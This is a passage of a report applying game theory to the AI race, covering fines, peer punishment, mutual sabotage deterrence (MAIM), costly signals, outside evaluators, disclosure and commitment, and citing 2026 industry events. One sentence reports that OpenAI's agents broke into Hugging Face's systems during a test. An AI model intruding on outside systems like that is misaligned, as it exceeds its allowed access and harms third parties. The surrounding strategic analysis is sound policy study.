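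*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes a fixed rate of safety progress, but a real company can move staff from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic did during its delay in November 2026. If this raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 1 to 0.8, making pacing easier to sustain. But each firm might leave the safety research to the other.

Finally, both firms in the model know the disaster rate, how capability affects profit and where the safety level is. No AI company knows any of these with much confidence. Suppose the true disaster rate is 0.8 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm prefers a joint race to joint pacing, so its rival's threat to race does not deter it. Firms that agree on the rate may still disagree about the safety level. A firm that thinks it is still below that level sees no danger in speeding up, but its rival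 may see the same step as a breach and start the race that both wanted to avoid.

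## Penalties and sabotage as deterrents

A fine for a breach hurts only the offender, whereas racing in response also hurts careful developers. How well a fine deters depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator detects the offence.

### What a fine does to the matrix

Suppose that racing in the running prisoner's dilemma (*T* = 66, *R* = 60, *P* = 50, *S* = 34) carries an expected penalty of 10:

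| | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 56 |
| **Row races** | 56, 34 | 40, 40 |

The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A developer whose rival holds back now gets 60 by holding back too and 56 by racing, so it holds back. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gives it 40 instead of 34.

Any expected penalty between 6 and 16 does this. A developer gains 6 by racing against a cautious rival, so a penalty above 6 removes the temptation to break a working agreement. It gains 16 by racing against another racer, so above 16 holding back is dominant. For a penalty *f* between the two, the lowest confidence at which holding back makes sense is (16 − *f*)/10. If the regulator detects 30 per cent of offences, the fines have to be more than three times as large as these penalties:

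| Expected penalty | Fine at 30% detection | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 20 | 100% |
| **8** | 27 | 80% |
| **11** | 37 | 50% |
| **14** | 47 | 20% |
| **16** | 53 | None |

Under a moderate fine, developers therefore still need to trust each other. With a fine of 25, a developer no longer gains by cheating on a careful rival, but each must still be 85 per cent sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

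A penalty deters racing more effectively than an equal increase in shared danger. An expected penalty of 20 lowers *T* to 46 and *P* to 30, the same values as in the running assurance game, where racing is more dangerous. In that game, the danger also harms a cautious developer whose rival races, so *S* falls to 14 and a developer needs 53 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back before doing the same. The penalty leaves *S* at 34, so holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

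Regulators can't always make up for poor detection with larger fines. If a company can pay at most 30 before it goes bankrupt, the regulator must detect more than 53 per cent of offences to make holding back the dominant strategy. If the regulator also wrongly fines 10 per cent of careful developers, deterrence depends on the difference between the rates at which racers and careful developers are fined. The two fines needed then rise from 20 to 30 and from 53 to 80. At 80, a careful developer loses 8 on average to wrongful fines, most of the 10 it gains from mutual restraint compared with an unregulated race.

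### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies when regulation improves the outcome of an AI race. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating the best choice. In the simulations, 100 developers race in pairs through a series of steps towards a prize. Safe developers give up a small amount of payoff and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed, *s*, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

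In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Let *r* be the chance that a developer that is always unsafe suffers the setback. Measured in prizes per step, the payoffs are then roughly *R* = 1/2, *T* = (1 − *r*)*s*, *P* = (1 − *r*)*s*/2 and *S* = 0. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if it is risk-dominant, which requires

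*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe development is half as fast again as safe development (*s* = 1.5), these boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. The payoffs also show that the game changes at 67 per cent, where *T* falls below *R*:

| Chance of a setback | Game | What spreads | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Deadlock | Unsafe development | Harmful |
| **33% to 67%** | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development | Helpful |
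| **67% to 78%** | Assurance game | Unsafe development | Helpful |
| **Above 78%** | Assurance game | Safe development | None |

In the first row, "harmful" means harmful to the developers, because the model measures welfare by what they earn. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries stay the same when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they did not count harm to the public. The public could therefore find a 30 per cent risk intolerable even if developers in a hurry would accept it.

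The length of the race also determines whether ordinary fines work. In one example of a short race, the prize is worth 100 per step, while the market pays the two developers only 4 per step between them. A developer caught behaving unsafely loses its earnings for that step. When the risk of a setback is 60 per cent, unsafe development prevails even with a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, because the lost earnings are tiny compared with the prize.

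In a race of a million steps, the same prize adds only 0.01 per step, so current earnings matter much more. Detection then deters unsafe behaviour, and developers that copy their rival's last move can help keep the population safe. Long races can also produce too much caution, again judged only by developers' earnings. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in those cases. A fine on this year's revenue is probably too weak to deter companies that think AGI is near. An effective penalty would have to reduce their chance of winning the prize.

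### Punishment by other developers

In Han and colleagues' 2020 model, a careful developer can penalize an unsafe one by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, but this also slows the careful developer. When the risk is in the range where regulation helps, such penalties can reduce unsafe development even if both developers lose the same amount of speed.

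In the most extreme case, the punishment stops both developers and neither reaches the prize. With a 60 per cent risk and *s* = 1.5, this lowers *T* from 0.6 to about 0, but *P* stays at 0.3 because two unsafe developers do not punish each other. A developer then holds back only if it is at least about 38 per cent confident that its rival will too. A regulator can make restraint dominant by fining every racer, but punishment by careful rivals cannot, however severe, because nobody carries it out once everyone is racing.

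Careful developers can also reward one another with knowledge or staff, but this does better against unsafe developers than caution alone only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Punishment that greatly harms its target and does little harm to the punisher can suppress fast development even when the risk is low enough that developers as a group would benefit from it. Rewards avoid this problem, so Han and colleagues favour them while the level of danger is unknown, and favour strong penalties once it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

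Under both methods, developers are tempted to leave enforcement to others, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. In the model, a developer that gives rewards always does worse than a safe one that accepts them but gives none. Punishers have no such disadvantage while everyone is safe, because they have no one to punish. But they also have no reason to stay willing to punish, and if enough of them lose that willingness, unsafe developers can return.

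Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of five companies breaks an agreement. Stopping it would cost 8 and would be worth 5 to each of the other four. Together they would gain 20, but a company acting alone would pay 8 to gain 5. If the four split the cost, each would come out 3 ahead, but each would prefer to keep the full 5 while the other three paid. The companies could avoid this problem by funding an inspector before any breach. They could not count on fines to pay the inspector, because a fine that deters everyone raises no money.

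### Mutual assured AI malfunction

No regulator can fine the United States or China for racing, but each could try to disrupt the other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger them too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and because most companies guard their work poorly. They could begin with covert sabotage and move to open attacks if it failed. A state that expects this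 response will not bid for dominance, so if deterrence works, nobody has to carry out the threat.

The comparison with nuclear weapons can be misleading because the loser of a race to AGI might have no way to retaliate, so it would have to act before the winner finished. Under mutual assured destruction, each side waits to be attacked and then retaliates. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why waiting is safe. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *π* is 10 per cent, the gain must exceed nine times the damage.

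Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to profit from striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme and expect it to hold only for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

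### How reliable sabotage would have to be

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a forbidden act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the actor even if the act succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while attacking a rival's other assets is punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

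Denial has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Let *G* be what a state gains from a successful bid for superintelligence and *L* what it loses from a failed one, both compared with not trying. If sabotage stops the bid with probability *q*, the state is better off not trying only when

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the gain from success is nine times the loss from failure, sabotage must work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter a developer. MIRI doubts that it could work that often, because developers can restore earlier versions of a model and move work elsewhere. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down, though the essay concedes that this is a limited sample. It also notes that leaders who dislike risk might give up at a lower chance of failure than the formula requires.

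Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a related problem. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so *L* is close to zero and even a small chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would also have to spend heavily on protection and would face growing pressure from its rivals, so the threat would slow the racer down even if it did not stop it. This answers part of the objection, but the additional pressure amounts to punishment and brings the risk of a wider conflict.

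### Visibility and red lines

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows that the project exists and how far it has progressed. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might conceal data centres or spread training across many sites. Even a visible project may be hard to judge, since developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do.

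Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to watch foreign AI projects, and that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not show that MAIM would work, because a threat that depends on detecting a breach is weaker when detection is poor.

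Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular because a state must be able to see a breach before it can credibly threaten to respond, but it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. Ordinary spying could solve this problem if it revealed enough to make the first threats credible.

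*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that projects would need enough security to keep terrorists and other groups from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and disrupt them. Developers that improved their security to prevent theft could therefore weaken deterrence.

States would also have to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research without people. This line has the same weaknesses here as in an agreement. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could approach it in small steps, and MIRI adds that rivals might have too little time to react once a state crossed it.

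Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because no country disables another's power grid in the normal course of business, whereas AI companies automate more of their research because it is profitable. A rival would therefore find it much harder to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary progress.

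MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor this more easily and would have more time to respond, but it would delay some benefits of AI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states openly that members may use limited force against a state building superintelligence, as a last resort after diplomacy fails, and that they should stop once the danger is gone. It argues that a clear threat deters better than an ambiguous one and that written conditions make the threat harder to abuse.

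### Escalation and protected facilities

A state might also hesitate to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the possibility of American dominance to a real risk of nuclear war. If the United States expected this, it would not be deterred. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues warn that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

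Hendrycks and Khoja propose an escalation ladder that starts with small, covert responses and moves to larger, more open ones. This would show that the threat was serious and give a rival the chance to back down. The ladder helps only if the rival interprets the first step as a warning and not as the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that critics often blame MAIM for tensions that superintelligence would cause anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives this view some support by arguing that fear of American dominance could tempt adversaries into preventive attacks even at the risk of nuclear war. But if states are already tempted to attack, a doctrine that makes attacks more acceptable could increase the danger.

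The target could also protect its projects by dispersing, burying or defending them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take considerable time and effort and to make a developer less competitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

To prevent this, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Such restraint would be hard to sustain. Each state would like its rival's data centres to be exposed and its own to be safe, so if protection is affordable, the choice of whether to harden could be another prisoner's dilemma.

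Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify an attack. He instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor each other's progress, and make their data centres and wider societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, and they say their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI.

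Resilience raises *S*, the payoff from holding back while a rival races, because a state that can withstand a rival's lead loses less by falling behind. In an assurance game, the state then needs less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is still tempted to race against a cautious rival, since *T* remains greater than *R*.

### When both sides carry out the threat

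In Root's model of the United States and China, the threat of sabotage fails to make sabotage unnecessary, contrary to the hopes of MAIM's supporters. In the first version, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each country sabotages the other. Both use sabotage to compete, and neither can end it by stopping alone.

Root then adds three complications that each make the rivalry less stable: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Repeated play can sustain restraint in some contests, as it does under a grim trigger, but evidently not in all of them.

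Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not act as its makers intend. These risks could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation. They make racing less attractive even without inspections or attacks, but only if both countries recognise them. Sabotage could hinder that recognition, because a state that fears it has reason to hide its projects, including accidents that would show its rival how dangerous they are.

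## Credible signals: showing that one will hold back

A state that hides its AI projects from saboteurs also hides any restraint it exercises. Rivals that would be willing to hold back too may then race because they distrust it. A developer or government that wants to hold back therefore needs to give others reason to believe that it will.

### When talk is enough

Two friends who have lost each other in a city can find each other with one phone call. If one says she is going to the post office, the other can believe her, because she would gain nothing by misleading him. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff and nobody can enforce it. Developers that all wanted a limit on training compute, and did not mind what the limit was, could choose one in the same way.

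Cheap talk is less reliable in the running assurance game (*R* = 60, *T* = 46, *P* = 30, *S* = 14). Suppose Row promises to hold back. If Column believes this and holds back too, Row does best by keeping its word, which gives it 60 instead of 46. But if Row doubts Column and has already decided to race, it would make the same promise, because it gets 46 instead of 30 if Column holds back. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that Column learns nothing from such a promise. In 1996, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged the strength of his argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

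A developer that plans to race gains the difference between *T* and *P* if its rival believes its promise to hold back. In the minimum-effort experiments, a student who chose the lowest effort earned 70 cents whatever the others did, and so had nothing to gain by lying. In AI, the more a developer would gain by racing alone, the less its rivals can trust such a promise.

### Signals that cost something

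In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how people can prove something about themselves that others cannot observe. In his example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive, but it takes the better workers half as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else, and that the effort of earning the degree is as bad as losing 0.75 in pay for a better worker and 1.5 for a weaker one. The better worker gains by studying, because 2 − 0.75 is more than 1. The weaker one would be left with only 0.5 and does not study. Employers can therefore identify the better workers by their degrees.

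James Fearon applied the idea in 1997 to governments that want to show they would fight over something. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whether or not they fight. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Similarly, a developer that wants to show restraint can sink costs by going six weeks without training, since it can't get that time back if it later decides to race. It can also tie its hands by signing a contract with a penalty for racing.

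Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a state can make a concession to convince a rival that it would not exploit the rival's restraint. The concession must be large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it, but small enough that a cautious state could risk it without knowing how the rival would respond. Kydd used this argument to explain the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions, including a cut of half a million troops that he announced in December 1988.

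### A concession that a racer would not make

Suppose each of two developers is either cautious, with the payoffs of this report's assurance game, or a racer, with the payoffs of its prisoner's dilemma (*T* = 66, *R* = 60, *P* = 50, *S* = 34). Each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is cautious. A cautious developer will hold back only if it is at least 53 per cent confident that the other will too, so without better information both race.

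Suppose each of two developers decides, before choosing whether to race, whether to make a visible concession, such as delaying its next model. If both do, each believes the other is cautious. If either does not, both race.

If only cautious developers concede, a cautious developer that concedes has a 40 per cent chance of reaching mutual restraint and getting 60 instead of 30, an expected gain of 12. A racer that conceded would have a 40 per cent chance of fooling a cautious rival and getting 66 instead of 50, an expected gain of only 6.4. A concession that lowers a developer's payoff by more than 6.4 but less than 12 is therefore worth making for a cautious developer but not for a racer. With a reduction of 10, a cautious developer expects 32 if it concedes and 30 if it does not, while a racer expects 46.4 and 50 respectively.

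The concession has to be smaller when the developers trust each other less. If each thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that the other was cautious, the range would run from 3.2 to 6. Wary rivals can begin with small steps because a racer also expects to gain less from imitating them.

The method fails when the prize is too large. If racing alone were worth 90 to a racer, it would gain 40 from a successful deception, more than the 30 that a cautious developer gains by being believed. The racer would then be willing to make any concession that a cautious developer would. Developers that expect AGI to bring enormous power may be in this position. The cautious ones need a signal that is harder for a racer to send, like the degree in Spence's example.

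### The letter, the essay and the replies

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* demanded very little of its signatories. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the total had risen to 1,386 in a later copy. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but it committed no company to slowing down, so a company that meant to race could have let its staff sign.

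John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that does not depend on the signers giving anything up. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where companies may all want a slowdown without knowing that the others do. With a public list of names, each company can see what its rivals' staff think and knows that everyone else can see it too. But the list established only that many employees thought such mechanisms might be necessary, not that their employers would use them.

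The letter may also make secret racing a little harder, because employees who have publicly asked for a slower pace are probably more likely to object if their company speeds up. Business Standard reported that two Anthropic employees who left around September publicly criticised the industry, one for racing and the other for investing too little in safety.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter by proposing a plan. Only the first step, admitting outside evaluators, bound Anthropic immediately. Most of the plan depended on other people. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

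His rivals gave up even less in their replies. Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for a body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's qualification is more informative than his endorsement, because a company that meant to keep racing and only wanted its rivals' trust would have had no reason to add it.

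### Letting outsiders look

Admitting outside evaluators is closer to Spence's kind of signal, because a careless company has more to fear from them. Nolan (2026) reported the offer in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

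The offer's terms determine how hard it is to copy. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR could question the redactions in public.

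On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of the access Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six would stay for four months, and METR's first assessment would cover a single training run. None of the four would check whether OpenAI kept its own safety commitments. A developer intent on racing would find such terms easier to accept than Anthropic's, since it could still do a lot outside the agreed scope.

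Even with broad access, evaluators learn more about how careful a company is than about how fast it is developing AI. A company could follow all its safety rules and still develop as fast as it can. Evaluators can verify a slowdown only after the company has said exactly what it will slow down and by how much.

### What the pauses cost

In August, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its scaling. It had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, called an expensive decision. But a developer that cared only about winning might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, and its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Even a developer focused on winning would want to keep such a system from attacking outsiders or leaking the developer's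 secrets.

Rodriguez adds that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop to fix a security problem, but weaker evidence that it will hold back a model it wants to sell. The same doubt applies to its September pause, which followed another security failure.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. He compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Drivers can all see the flag, but an AI company cannot tell whether a quiet rival is holding back, repairing something or not ready.

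Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is easier to interpret because the company stated the minimum length in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the rules he wanted for the whole industry. How far the delay set Anthropic back is still uncertain, because smaller-scale research continued and the company may recover some of the lost time. Six weeks would also matter much less if its closest rival were several months from releasing a better model. Other companies would need to know how much time Anthropic recovered and how close that rival was to judge whether a company intent on racing would have accepted the same delay.

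When an American company holds back a model, Beijing has less reason than OpenAI to treat this as a credible signal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait another six months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to slow down. But a slowdown that barely reduces the American lead gives China little evidence that the United States would ever accept a smaller one.

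### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

Sceptics think the calls to slow down come from the leading companies' desire to stay ahead. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, a feature with the same name as the letter.

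Amodei's essay gives these critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic was then preparing to go public, so it had a commercial interest in how investors saw it.

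In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Ojha answers that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and did not change his position as Anthropic caught up. This makes it unlikely that he invented the argument to protect a lead, but it is not conclusive, because a company that is behind also benefits when the leader slows down.

Sacrifices would be better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not.

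Responsible behaviour can also benefit the company that practises it, which makes it harder to interpret. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This is a good way to spread safety measures. But if a measure attracts talented staff, a company that cares only about hiring will adopt it too, so rivals learn little from seeing it.

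A leader may both fear the technology and want to stay ahead. Its rivals need to know whether it would hold back even if that meant losing the lead. Support for a common ceiling would therefore be much stronger evidence of this than support for a freeze, which preserves the lead.

### What inspections give away

A developer that others can inspect doesn't have to waste time or money to prove that it is holding back. Inspections can also build trust gradually. Kaplow argued in 2022 that states comply with the nuclear nonproliferation regime only as long as others do, and that the regime's track record helps resolve their doubts about one another.

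But inspections can expose information that a company needs to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Letting evaluators see the secrets but publish only evidence and conclusions partly solves this, but outsiders must then trust the evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI choose themselves. A company and its evaluators may also disagree about what to publish, because the information the company most wants to protect can be necessary for judging how dangerous its model is.

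According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that leading companies agree not to push their models past a set level of perplexity until safety monitoring caught up. He proposed this measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text as a way to compare companies directly. OpenAI published figures for its own models, which fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest ones. (Perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, so these are probably logarithms or something similar.) Rivals would need an outside audit to trust such numbers, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score.

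Publishing such figures also shows rivals how far ahead a company is. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes earlier research in which firms reveal their progress to show strength and commitment to the race, or to drive out nervous competitors. Rivals may therefore see a show of strength when a company discloses its capabilities in order to be open.

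### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask when states race more safely if they know each other's capabilities. They extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which public knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, by adding luck. A state whose score (its capability minus its safety level) is higher by *d* wins with probability

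1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m*, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a lead counts. When *m* is 0, the race is a lottery. When *m* is very large, the higher score practically always wins.

Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. It follows from the model that each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of *m* and their enmity, or full safety if the result is more than 1. With enmity at 0.9, where 1 would mean that defeat is as bad as disaster, the results are:

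| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning for a state that alone cuts safety by 0.1 | Safety level both choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| **4** | 60% | 0.56 | 44% |
| **6** | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| **10** | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |

Learning that a rival is level is harmless in an uncertain race but very dangerous in a decisive one. Learning that the rival is far ahead or far behind tends to make both sides safer, because the laggard sees that cutting corners would gain it little and the leader has room to be careful. If capabilities are secret, a weak state does not know whether its rival is weak too, so it may take risks that it would have recognised as pointless had it known the rival was far ahead.

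Either secrecy or openness can thus be more dangerous. In one set of calculations with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy was riskier when *m* was below about 6, and openness was riskier when it was above. A race in which states did not know even their own capabilities was always at least as safe as one in which each state knew only its own.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were far behind and give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure of the real Soviet capability might have prevented the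 race.

The lesson of Sputnik's launch in October 1957 was the opposite. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress, and the United States, which was close behind, gave speed a higher priority and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since Cold War leaders had many other reasons to build missiles and satellites.

### Why the models disagree

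In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety levels once, as teams do in Armstrong's, so they cannot use what they learn about a rival to enforce a bargain. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other, and hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information about rivals could help enforce a bargain if agreements were possible.

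A laggard's response to falling behind also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Between bitter enemies, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work. Showing a capable enemy that it has fallen further behind could therefore make it more reckless, even though the same news would discourage a less hostile rival from taking risks.

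Disclosure can also change what states believe about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on a bomb. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. A company that publishes a reliable recipe for progress could make the race more decisive, even if it says nothing about its own position.

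The purpose of an inspection therefore determines what the inspector should report. To sustain an agreement, each side needs to know that the other is complying, but not how close the other is to a breakthrough. A limit on the share of chips used for capabilities research would let an inspector confirm compliance without revealing how good anyone's models were. A ceiling on capability would make this harder, because a company that stopped at the ceiling would show its rivals exactly how capable its models were.

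## Commitment: making restraint last

An inspector can confirm that a company is holding back today, but not that it will still hold back next year, when a rival may be closer or investors less patient. A company that only intends to hold back can change its mind without penalty. Its rivals can rely on its restraint only if it makes a commitment, a step that removes some of its later options or penalises it for taking them.

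Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that losing an option can leave a player better off. One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose the victim if he talked, so it would be safe to let him go. Schelling also noted that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which is valuable because few people would lend to a company that no court could hold to its promises.

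### What a binding promise does in each game

Suppose Row can bind itself to hold back no matter what Column does, for example by giving a third party control of its chips. Column then responds as if Row had visibly moved first. In the running prisoner's dilemma (*T* = 66, *R* = 60, *P* = 50, *S* = 34), Column races, and Row gets 34 instead of the 50 it would get from a mutual race. In the running assurance game (*R* = 60, *T* = 46, *P* = 30, *S* = 14), Column holds back too, without making any promise of its own, and Row's payoff rises from 30 to 60.

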